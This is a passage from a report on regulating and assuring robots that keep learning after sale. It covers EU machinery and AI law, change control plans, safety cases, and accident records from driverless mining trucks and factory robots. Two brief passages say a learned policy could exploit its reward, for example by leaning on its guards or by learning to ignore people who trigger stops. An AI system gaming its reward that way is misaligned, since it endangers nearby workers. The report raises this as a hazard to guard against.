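4. The investigator compares the two versions. The logs show that the arm usually stayed 60 cm from the worker under version 208 and 10 cm under version 212, and that the policy itself proposed the closer path. If version 208 had also come this close, rollback would not solve the problem.
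5. The operators load version 208 and test it with a dummy in the worker's place. The site adds a minimum distance to the safety controller, because a later version could find the direct path again.
6. The supervisor explains to the workers what happened and which movements they can now expect. Operators restart the arms one at a time, with updates still blocked.
7. The developer sets aside the recordings made under version 212. At 72 boxes an hour per arm, that is about 2,300 boxes. If the arm had begun to move closer under version 209, the developer also has to remove the recordings made since then.
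8. The developer corrects the reward or the labels, retrains from a version that predates the drift, and adds the contact to the recorded cases that every new version must pass. The site manager and the developer then restart updates together, beginning with one robot and nobody within its reach.

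## Deciding which updates need fresh approval

When the site restarts its updates after an accident, the next policy version may move the arms in ways that nobody assessed when the site bought them. European Union law rarely treats an arm as a different machine because of such a change. It does so only if the manufacturer did not foresee the change, the change adds risk, and the arm then needs certain new protective measures. An update can therefore need new tests, or even be too dangerous to release, without needing fresh legal approval.

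### When a change makes a new machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Before a machine goes on sale or into use, its manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, which shows that the machine meets the EU's safety requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which means that the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

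1. Did the change happen after the machine went on sale or into service? Digital changes count as well as physical ones.
2. Was it outside what the manufacturer had foreseen or planned?
3. Does it create a new hazard or increase an existing risk?
4. Does the machine now need guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough?

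Suppose the packing arm learns the direct path past a worker's hands. If the manufacturer sold it as an arm that keeps learning to pack, and planned for that learning, the answer to question 2 is no, and the change is not a substantial modification, even if the arm now touches people 60 times as often.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer sold the arm with a frozen policy, and the site added the learning itself. If the site must install another scanner and reprogram the safety controller to use it, the change is a substantial modification. If the site only has to lower an existing speed limit, it probably isn't, because the site has added no guard or device. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, describes the test more loosely in its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law. They refer to changes that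 require "new significant protective measures", a phrase a regulator could use to argue for a wider reading.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including the new assessment, the technical documents and the CE marking. This would be a lot of work for a warehouse that only wanted faster packing. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who legally become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

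A change that is not a substantial modification can still make the arm unlawful to sell. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its machine does not meet the safety requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities immediately. The manufacturer would have to correct the arm on the direct path even though the change did not require fresh approval.

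### Whose plans count

The exception for foreseen changes gives manufacturers a reason to describe future learning as broadly as possible. But the risk assessment must cover the hazards a manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution, and the recitals extend this to foreseen software updates. A manufacturer that plans for "any improvement in packing" must therefore show that the arm will be safe after any such improvement. That is realistic only if equipment outside the policy limits what the arm can do. A narrower description is easier to assess, but more later updates will fall outside it.

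The law refers to the plans of the machine's manufacturer, which may not be the company that trains the policy. A bare robot arm is usually "partly completed machinery", because it cannot do a specific job until someone builds it into a cell. The company that builds the packing cell is the manufacturer of the complete machine, and a third company may supply the policy over the internet. The policy supplier's training plan makes an update foreseen only if the cell's manufacturer has adopted the plan. A buyer should check that the manufacturer's own risk assessment describes the learning.

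It is also unclear who counts as making a modification when a fleet trains itself. The Machinery Regulation places the duty on the person or company that makes the modification, and it has no special rule for a robot that alters its own policy. The most likely candidates are the developer that runs the training program and the site whose workers correct the robot. A contract can settle who does and pays for the assessment, but it cannot remove the legal duty.

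Arms placed on the market before 20 January 2027 can remain there under the old directive. But if someone substantially modifies such an arm after the new law applies, the new assessment would presumably follow the new law. According to the recitals, a European Commission report found in 2020 that the old directive left gaps for AI and robotics.

### When a safety function learns

Most manufacturers of learning robots will be able to assess their own products. The Machinery Regulation requires assessment by an independent body only for certain listed categories. These do not normally include a packing arm whose policy learns but whose stops and speed limits are conventional. A floor scanner is on the list as a device that detects people, so its manufacturer can assess it without an independent body only by following standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

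However, an independent body, known as a notified body, must assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". This applies whether a company sells the system separately or builds it into a robot. For a built-in system, the body assesses only that system, not the whole robot. The reasons given in the recitals for this stricter procedure are the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connections to other systems.

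The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers some common designs, such as a camera system that a developer trains to recognise hands and then freezes before sale. The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", which suggests that the frozen system needs no outside assessment under this heading. But they also describe the excluded software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and that description does not fit a neural network well.

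A detector that the developer retrains every month is harder still to classify, because its behaviour evolves after sale even though it does not change itself. Its manufacturer should ask a notified body before assuming that the exclusion applies. The Commission can also add new categories to the list if they carry a serious inherent risk and, for example, the methods for assessing that risk are uncertain. It could therefore require outside assessment of learned policies that perform no safety function.

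### Limits on learning and records of it

Some requirements apply even when the manufacturer assesses its own robot. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, and the Machinery Regulation explicitly applies this ban to the learning phase. A self-evolving robot must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the robot at any time to keep it safe.

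The limit on the arm's movement space would not by itself rule out the direct path, because the worker's hands and the tray are inside that space. The ordinary requirement to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts does apply. An assessor who checks only that the arm stays inside its cell would miss the problem.

Another provision prohibits a machine's parameters from changing "in an uncontrolled way" if the change could be hazardous. It was probably written for ordinary machine settings, but a policy's weights are parameters too. Sending a fleet an untested version every 50 training steps could breach the provision. The developer's best defence would be that the fixed limits keep any such change from becoming hazardous. No court has interpreted the provision, since the Regulation does not apply yet.

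The law also requires several kinds of record:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Versions of safety software installed after sale, and data about interventions in the control system | Five years after installation |
| Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year after collection |
| Evidence of changes to installed software or its configuration | None stated |
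| Technical documents and declaration of conformity | Ten years after sale or first use |

The five-year record covers versions of safety software, and a packing policy is not safety software if separate equipment protects the worker. The record might therefore omit the policy version that was running when a robot hit someone. The first two records also exist solely to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. A site that wants to investigate its own accidents needs the fuller log described in the previous section.

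Under the same safety requirements, manufacturers are supposed to avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. This weakens any risk assessment that depends on one person watching 20 robot arms for a rare mistake.

### How the AI Act treats systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. Broadly, an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. A hand detector that keeps learning after release could qualify. An ordinary packing policy probably would not, because the Machinery Regulation does not require a third party to assess it.

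Under the AI Act, a provider can use the technical documents for the first conformity assessment to describe future changes to a learning system and its performance. The documents must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements. Changes that follow the description are not substantial modifications and need no new assessment. The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This can happen in a physical robot when a packing policy favours one path and so determines which data it later trains on.

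The AI Act's threshold for a new assessment is lower than the Machinery Regulation's. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. If retraining made a hand detector miss more hands in dark gloves, so that it was no longer accurate enough to meet those requirements, that would be a substantial modification. Under the Machinery Regulation it might not be, because the site could restore the earlier version without adding any protective device.

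### What the Digital Omnibus changed for machinery

Under the original AI Act, machinery would have had to meet the high-risk rules directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a list of products to which most of those rules do not apply directly. The EU published the law on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and it took effect three days later. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

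The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission can do this through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

| Date | What applies |
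|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's main high-risk rules for the uses it lists separately, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products that it still covers directly |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry over the AI Act's article on conformity assessment, which contains the exception for predetermined changes. The Commission must carry over the rule on feedback loops, and the duty to document predetermined changes should carry over in some form. The Commission's new power covers only the annex of safety requirements, so it cannot use that power to change the definition of a substantial modification, which is in the main text. Unless legislators amend that definition, the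 Machinery Regulation's higher threshold will determine when a learned change needs a new assessment.

Critics worry about the period before the new requirements are in place. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and does not brake. Nobody can later tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article argues that the Omnibus leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific obligations.

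This is right about training data and quality management but overstated for robots that learn. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions, limit what learning can change, and require a year's record of safety-related decisions. Those rules would cover the forklift only if its braking system counted as self-evolving, so they might not apply if the developer had frozen the system before sale.

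Until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, a high-risk system that follows the corresponding AI Act standards will count as meeting the new AI requirements. Manufacturers still have to assess the risks, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to take account of the current state of science and technology to avoid liability.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

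In the United States, no federal agency approves industrial robots before sale, so an update to a packing policy does not need federal approval. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces this duty, along with general rules on guarding machines and isolating them from power during maintenance. An employer whose robot became dangerous after an update could breach this duty even if the supplier had released the update.

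The US national robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopted the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. It is voluntary unless a contract or local rule makes it binding, but inspectors can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. A company that ignores the standard's limits after an update would therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have known of the danger.

In Great Britain, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 follow the EU's old directive, so they were not written for self-evolving machines. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats a machine as new if someone has modified it heavily enough. Separate rules on work equipment require employers to keep machines suitable for their work and to inspect them after exceptional events that could have made them unsafe. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers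 align product rules with newer EU law. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements.

China's Work Safety Law requires companies that adopt new technology or equipment to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train their workers. The national industrial robot standards, GB 11291, are based on earlier editions of ISO 10218. They help limit what an arm can do, but offer little guidance on when a newly learned movement needs approval.

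In all three countries, the employer's continuing duty matters more than whether an update creates a new machine. A company operating in several countries can use one written plan for its updates as long as it checks each country's current rules, because governments may add measures for AI-controlled robots at short notice.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system for approving changes to medical devices in advance. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

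A plan has three parts. It describes the intended changes, including whether they will reach every device or only some sites, and whether people or software will install them. It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, provided that the retrained software finds at least as many strokes as before in a fixed set of test images. Using the software to look for tumours would need a new application.

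The approach suits learning robots because it separates improvements to an existing job from a change of job. But robots are harder to test than the stroke software, which can analyse the same stored images after every update. A robot needs physical tests as well as recordings.

The two systems also differ in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a medical device manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, a manufacturer of packing cells would usually write, assess and approve its own plan, unless a safety function learns. A buyer who wants an independent opinion would have to pay for one.

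### A short plan for a packing robot

The plan below uses the packing arm from the earlier sections. At 0.5 m/s, that arm needed 0.89 m of separation from a person. The same formula gives about 0.56 m at 0.25 m/s. A real cell would need its own measurements.

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New weights for the packing policy, trained on recordings from this fleet. The goods are sealed cartons and plastic bottles, up to 2 kg. |
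| Fixed limits | The arm moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, slows to 0.25 m/s when a person is within 0.9 m and stops when a person is within 0.6 m. It stays inside the marked space. The training program cannot write to the safety controller. |
| Tests | Testers replay recorded near misses. The candidate and version 208 then each make 1,200 attempts on arms excluded from training, beside a dummy worker. Testers record success, distance, speed and force. |
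| Release rule | The site releases at most one version a month. The tests must show that success is no more than one percentage point below that of version 208, with no closer approach to the dummy and no broken limit. The site manager signs the release, which goes to 2 arms, then 8, 32 and 96. |
| Rollback trigger | The arm touches a person or breaks a limit, protective stops double, or the running total of distances raises an alarm. The supervisor stops the arms and blocks updates, the developer pauses training, and operators restore the last accepted version. |
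| Outside the plan | A new gripper, job, type of goods, cell layout, base model or training method, or any change to the fixed limits, goes back to the manufacturer for assessment. |

An update that makes the robot fold flaps faster would fall within the plan. An update for glass jars would fall outside it, even if it used the same training method, because the first assessment did not cover the hazard of broken glass. Moving the worker to the other side of the tray would also fall outside the plan, even though the policy would not change.

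The plan should also limit repeated attempts to pass a test. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable versions, and the developer submits 12 of them in a year. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. After two failures in a row, the site could suspend the plan until someone finds the cause. It should also keep the failed results, because a version that passed on the twelfth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

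Even with no contacts in the 1,200 attempts, the true contact rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400, so the plan relies on the fixed limits to prevent serious injuries.

### Safety cases

A safety case for a plan like this starts with a claim, such as "the arm is acceptably safe for the worker who refills the tray". It then breaks the claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. An assessor can then challenge a particular step in the reasoning, which would be harder with a folder of unrelated test reports.

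In their May 2026 briefing, Hawkins and McDermid of the University of York call their approach BIG, for "Balanced, Integrated, and Grounded". They draw on expert advice and industrial examples, including autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots. They argue that safety assurance gives companies a practical basis for adopting such robots and should not be seen as a barrier to innovation.

A safety case has to cover the whole system, as factory vehicles and humanoids show. A factory vehicle can usually be made safe by stopping it, so much of its safety case rests on detecting people early enough and braking reliably. A humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby, so its safety case may have to rely on the software that keeps it upright. Training that changes this software also changes part of the safety argument.

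For the packing arm, the safety case can show which evidence an update leaves intact:

| Claim | Evidence | After a policy update |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are strict enough for this cell | Stopping distances and contact measurements | Still valid if the layout, tools and loads are the same |
| The safety equipment enforces the limits | Failure rates and function tests | Still valid if the checksum of the settings matches |
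| Training cannot change the limits | Tests of network access | Needs checking if the training system has changed |
| The new version packs well and keeps its distance | Release tests | Needs new evidence every time |
| The worker knows how the arm moves | Demonstrations and briefings | Needs new evidence if the movements have changed |

Manufacturers can afford frequent updates if they repeat only the tests that depend on the policy. The most expensive evidence concerns equipment that the policy cannot alter, so it remains valid after an update. Separating the evidence in this way also exposes weak arguments. If a manufacturer's only evidence that the arm will avoid a worker is the policy's record of avoiding workers, every update removes the support for the main claim.

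### Approving versions, approving the process, or keeping learning out

If every version needs approval, an assessor can test the actual policy that will run, and an investigator can later compare the policy that ran with the approved one. Approval then doesn't depend on predicting how future training will turn out. This is practical for a developer who trains in rounds and releases a few versions a year, but not for a fleet that updates continuously.

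Requiring approval for every version can also delay safety improvements. If an arm keeps knocking bottles towards a worker and the corrected policy takes three months to approve, the worker faces the hazard for another three months. Supporters of the requirement can reply that the site should stop the arm until then, but managers with orders to fill may be reluctant to stop it.

Approving a bounded process avoids most of this delay, but the approver has to judge versions that do not exist yet, using tests chosen before anyone knows what the policy will learn. If the plan includes tests of the arm's distance from the worker but not of how hard it grips, a policy that squeezes bottles until they burst may pass the tests and be released. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in a permissive plan, which matters more where the manufacturer approves its own plan.

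Some safety engineers would not let safety functions learn after release at all. When a detector misses a hand, the miss usually goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a person notices it, so the detector may never be corrected for that failure. It could also learn to ignore things that often cause unnecessary stops, including people. A packing policy gets better feedback because someone eventually finds the spoiled cartons.

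A ban on learning in the field seems justified for safety functions that protect people from serious injury. Fixed detectors can also become less reliable, for example when workers start wearing gloves of a new colour, and a system that learned from the site might recognise them sooner. But the developer can collect the new images, retrain the detector away from the site and have an independent body assess the result, which is slower but keeps most of the benefit. EU law does not ban such learning, but it forbids hazardous changes to the safety settings and requires outside assessment.

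A single robot can combine these approaches. For the packing arm, the most convincing arrangement is to keep the safety functions fixed between approvals, let the policy change under a plan, and require a new assessment for any change outside that plan. This works only if the fixed safety functions can prevent every serious injury the policy could cause. They may do so for an arm that packs light cartons, but not for an arm that could crush a bottle of bleach, or for a humanoid that relies on its policy to stay upright beside someone. For those robots, the learned policy is part of the protection, so each new version needs its own approval before it works near people.

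## The safety record in heavy industry

A mining truck or loader can kill someone in a single contact, so anyone approving a policy that keeps changing on such a machine would want to see an accident record first. There appear to be no public injury data from any heavy industry on machines that keep learning by reinforcement after release, and very few of these machines exist. The nearest evidence comes from driverless mining trucks, in commercial use since 2008, and from ordinary factory robots. Engineers write and update the software for both, so their accidents are evidence about automation in general and only indirectly about learning.

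### Which heavy machines learn at work

Reinforcement learning for heavy machines mostly takes place in simulation. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained a five-tonne John Deere loader to rock up onto its front wheels, balance, drive over bumps 75 cm high and land gently. They write that the size and weight of such machines can make physical experiments "exceedingly dangerous". In *Autonomous 5-ton John Deere skid-steer loader trained to perform acrobatic maneuvers*, Tyson gives a different reason for using simulation, saying that learning on the hardware was not considered practical.

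The researchers recorded the real loader for just under two hours to learn how its wheels respond to commands, and used the recordings to make the simulator more accurate. The finished policies then ran on the loader without further training. Lorentz and colleagues mention adapting them on the machine only as a possible next step.

Their trials also tested the policy slightly outside its training conditions, which were simulations with the loader's arm raised to between 29° and 31°. The real loader got onto two wheels and stayed there in all 11 attempts with the arm at 28° and all 12 at 31°, but in only 11 of 14 at 34°. In the other three, it overshot and its bucket hit the ground. If the arm's height made no difference, all three failures would fall in the 34° group about 5% of the time, so the evidence that height matters is modest. But the researchers' explanation is plausible. They say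 that raising the arm increases the machine's inertia and makes it harder to slow down.

A bar at the back and small wheels on the bucket protected the loader from damage. The researchers left both out of the simulator so that the policy could not learn to exploit them. A machine that learns on the job trains with its guards in place, so it could learn to lean on them if that earned more reward.

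A few researchers do train on the machine itself. *Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes an 11.5-ton excavator that learned to move its bucket along a set path without demonstrations or practice in simulation. Neural networks learn to predict how the arm will respond to each valve command. A planner uses these predictions to compare many sequences of commands, then carries out the first command of the best sequence. After 20 minutes of practice, the excavator was about as accurate as earlier learned controllers trained on 100 to 150 minutes of data. After 40 minutes, its average error at high speed was below a centimetre.

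The reward makes speed worthwhile only when the movement is accurate. Progress along the path earns

ρ × Δφ × exp(−c²/σ²),

where Δφ is the progress, ρ is its weight, c is the deviation from the path and σ sets the tolerance. When the deviation equals σ, progress earns 37% of its full value, and at twice σ it earns 2%. The other terms penalise deviation, abrupt commands and high joint speeds. None of them concerns people.

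Canales and colleagues limited the excavator's valve commands to half of their full range in the first round of practice, then raised the limit by ten percentage points a round, reaching the full range in the sixth. A software barrier also blocked commands that would push a joint too far. These limits protect the machine while its predictions are still poor, but they would do little for a bystander. The researchers retrained the model after each round and put it straight into the next one.

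Other examples are further from learning on the job. Yoo, Jung and Kim (2024), in *3D Operation of Autonomous Excavator based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained their policy and chose its best version in simulation, then tried it on a real excavator. Research on wheel loaders goes back at least to 2020, when a conference paper cited in *Learning the Approach During the Short-loading Cycle Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) described using reinforcement learning to adapt a bucket-filling network. Actor's wheel loader in Utah works at a commercial site, but its developers improve it in rounds, using imitation learning. Steelmaking, shipbuilding and energy appear to have no published example of a robot that keeps learning by reinforcement in commercial service.

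### The fall in incidents at Jimblebar

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around a mine. Driverless ones follow mapped lanes, and a control system gives each truck permission to use a stretch of road. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) cites an industry count of 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, two thirds of them in Australia. *Machine Situational Awareness* (McNinch) puts the current number above 2,000, or about 3.5% of all haul trucks in use.

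A widely repeated figure about the safety of driverless trucks comes from Jimblebar, an iron ore mine that BHP runs in Western Australia. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, classified 998 truck incidents in the mine's database from the financial years 2014 to 2018, while driverless trucks were replacing crewed ones. The rate across all trucks fell 91%, from 589 incidents per million hours to 51. McNinch's slides use the figure as evidence for automation, and the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) also cites it.

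The study's other figures make it hard to attribute the whole fall to driverless trucks. Over the full period, crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, only 11% fewer. Most of the fall came in the final year, when the rate dropped from 540 to 51. Replacing crewed trucks with driverless ones cannot cut the rate tenfold if their rates are similar.

The published rates also conflict with each other. The highest rate for any single year is 858, but the rates for the whole period are 968 and 866. An average over several years cannot exceed the highest yearly rate, so the study must have counted hours or incidents in two ways, or one set of figures is wrong.

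The study also lacks a comparison with a similar mine that kept its drivers. It follows one mine over time, during which the operation grew and staff gained experience. Some incidents may have gone unreported, and the mine had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" effects instead of "safety", so the researchers found them only after widening their search.

The injury counts are better evidence. Pascoe and colleagues list 136 driver injuries among the 566 incidents with crewed trucks, and three technician injuries among the 432 with driverless trucks. The published rates imply about 585,000 crewed hours and 499,000 driverless hours. That gives 233 injuries per million hours with a driver and 6 without, or 97% fewer. The hours are uncertain for the reasons above, but the gap would still be large if they were off by a factor of two. Many of the injured drivers had hurt their backs,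 necks or shoulders, and those injuries stopped when nobody sat in the cab.

The kinds of incident changed too. Lane breaches, in which a truck drifted out of its assigned path, made up 44% of the driverless incidents. Many began on wet roads or when a truck lost its network connection and braked.

Mining companies also report safety improvements. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, BHP says Jimblebar has 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near-miss collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its crewed ones. The driverless sites are mostly in Australia, so local rules or training may explain part of the difference. In a separate talk, *Global perspectives on mining automation*, Haight (2023) reported that an unnamed company claimed a 30–35% reduction in injuries. None of these comparisons is a controlled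 study, but all favor automation.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick wrote their review for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which funded it. They visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States, and staff at all of them reported safety benefits. They also list new risks, such as lost communications, mistakes in entering data and too much trust in the machines. Only Australian authorities could give them detailed accounts of accidents.

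### How the collisions happened

Western Australia's mining regulator published summaries of 53 incidents with driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that in 18 of them a crewed vehicle entered a truck's path. Seven of those 18 ended in a collision. In ten other incidents, a truck lost its grip on a wet road.

The accident most like one that a learned change in behaviour could cause happened at Jimblebar in August 2014, when software changed a driverless truck's route without the knowledge of a driver sharing the road. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a controller directed the truck around a turning loop on the night shift. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked its intersection on the ground or told other drivers about it. A water cart was coming the other way.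 Its driver had a screen that could show the truck's path, but did not realise where the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart too late to stop from about 40 km/h, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. WorkSafe criticised how the mine managed changes to its road plan.

Wet roads caused a second collision at Jimblebar at about 11pm on 16 March 2019, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. An empty truck lost its grip in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. BHP blamed "a fast-moving weather system", as Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* reports. Both trucks were driverless, so nobody was at risk. Pascoe and colleagues explain that these trucks could not detect wet roads and relied on people to set lower speed limits. In May 2018, another driverless truck had slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto its cab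 side, where a driver could have been badly hurt.

Lost communications contributed to a collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine on 11 February 2019. A driverless truck lost its connection while reversing and stopped. When the connection came back, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it. The driverless truck stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked one. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, arguing that some error had clearly occurred, and they point out that the vehicle behind could have had people in it.

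In August 2023, a driverless truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland while a worker was present. *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* (2023) and *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, both in Australia's Mining Monthly, describe the accident. After the mine lost communications, the excavator's operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and a waiting driverless truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom away in time, and the truck hit it. Nobody was hurt. The state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after an outage. The union's safety representative argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground nearby.

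In December 2019, two other driverless trucks nearly hurt the people who had come to restart them. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* reports that the trucks had stopped, as designed, after a communications trailer failed. The control system keeps trucks away from registered vehicles. When workers switched off this protection for the vehicles they had arrived in, both trucks could resume their routes. One moved as an operator entered its cab, and the other as a second operator was about to climb aboard.

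In all three cases, the trucks had stopped safely, and the danger came when they started again. This supports the rule that a stopped machine must not restart until a person has checked the scene and released it.

Supervision failed to prevent a collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019. A trainee was overseeing three semi-autonomous dozers from a remote workstation. While the trainee dealt with a problem on one, another reversed into an excavator with an operator inside. The dozer kept driving toward its programmed position, hitting the excavator repeatedly for about 14 seconds. The operator was unhurt. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that the screen showed the approaching collision, but only in a small side panel.

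Human drivers have accidents of the same kind. In February 2025, a crewed haul truck reversed into an excavator at the Mt Arthur North mine and pushed part of the cabin inwards, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with excavator*. The truck began reversing before the two operators had confirmed the movement with each other. Haul trucks were dangerous long before they were automated. NIOSH's *Haul truck safety research* (2022) counts 54 fatal incidents involving them at US surface mines between 2005 and 2021.

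### Deaths and injuries around factory robots

People have died in accidents with industrial robots since at least 1979. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with a death that January at a Ford plant in Michigan, where robots collected parts from shelves and the automated inventory system had a problem. It also covers deaths in 1981 and 1984.

More recent deaths also involve people who entered a robot's space to fix something. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* summarises a US case from March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment. The worker watched two full cycles, stepped towards one of the robots during the third and was struck on the head.

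In April 2025, Ronald Adams died at the carmaker Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian newspaper article that relays reporting by the Detroit News, says he was working on a machine for washing engine parts when the robotic arm that served it crushed him. His widow's lawsuit alleges somebody had used a special key to bypass the machine's safety interlock. The machine's supplier replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. Two days before the accident, a worker had reported that the robot system moved while in a trial mode. Nothing in the article suggests that the arm used AI or learned from experience.

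No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish that a robot injured someone because of a policy it had learned. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few such robots worked near people and accident reports seldom describe the software. An up-to-date official national count of deaths and injuries from industrial robots also appears not to exist, so nobody can calculate how much more or less often learning robots hurt people than other robots do.

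Robots can affect injury rates without touching anyone, as statistics from Amazon's warehouses show. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, based partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, including strains and repetitive-motion injuries. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase.

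The study is relevant to a packing arm that learns to work faster, although it covers warehousing rather than heavy industry and does not show that any particular robot caused an injury. If the arm goes from 54 boxes an hour to 68, the worker beside it has to refill the tray 26% more often. That pace could strain the worker's shoulder even if the arm kept a safe distance all day, and a record of robot contacts would miss the injury.

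### What applies to robots that learn

The strongest finding from the mines is that injuries fall when people no longer have to be in or near the machine. This should hold for a loader that keeps learning, because it cannot hit people who aren't there, whatever its policy does. The finding is not evidence that a packing arm is safe with a worker beside it. Driverless trucks also operate in restricted areas, where other vehicles carry special equipment and drivers have special training.

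Accidents that follow a change are also relevant, although no truck in the record had learned anything. Besides the water cart collision, Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a driverless drill rig that left its area in May 2018 because somebody had entered an updated boundary incorrectly. It stopped about 15 metres from a crewed rig after workers raised the alarm. People made both mistakes while editing plans, which they do far less often than a training program publishes a new policy.

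The number of changes matters even if each one is unlikely to cause harm. Suppose one change in 1,000 introduces a serious hazard that nobody notices in time. A site that makes one change a month has a 1.2% chance of at least one such hazard in a year. If a training program releases a version every working hour, or 2,000 a year, the chance is 86%. These percentages only illustrate the effect of frequency, because small policy updates may be much safer than edits to a road plan, and successive updates are not independent.

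Mine workers also come to rely on how the trucks behave. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way and passed less than 10 metres from a driverless truck, which had braked to a stop. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. If further learning made the truck brake later, relying on it in this way could be fatal.

The mining record doesn't cover most of the other hazards of learning. No truck in it exploited its reward, forgot an old skill or came gradually closer to people over many updates, because the trucks' software could not do these things. A mine operator therefore can't cite a good record with driverless trucks as evidence that a learning policy is free of these faults.

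### What a clean record can prove

Komatsu's *AHS and Safety* claims that there have been no injuries related to driverless haul trucks since the company first sold them in 2008. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the water cart driver was injured in 2014 and Pascoe and colleagues count three injured technicians at Jimblebar. Komatsu may have meant only its own trucks, since WorkSafe Western Australia's report does not name the maker of the truck that hit the water cart.

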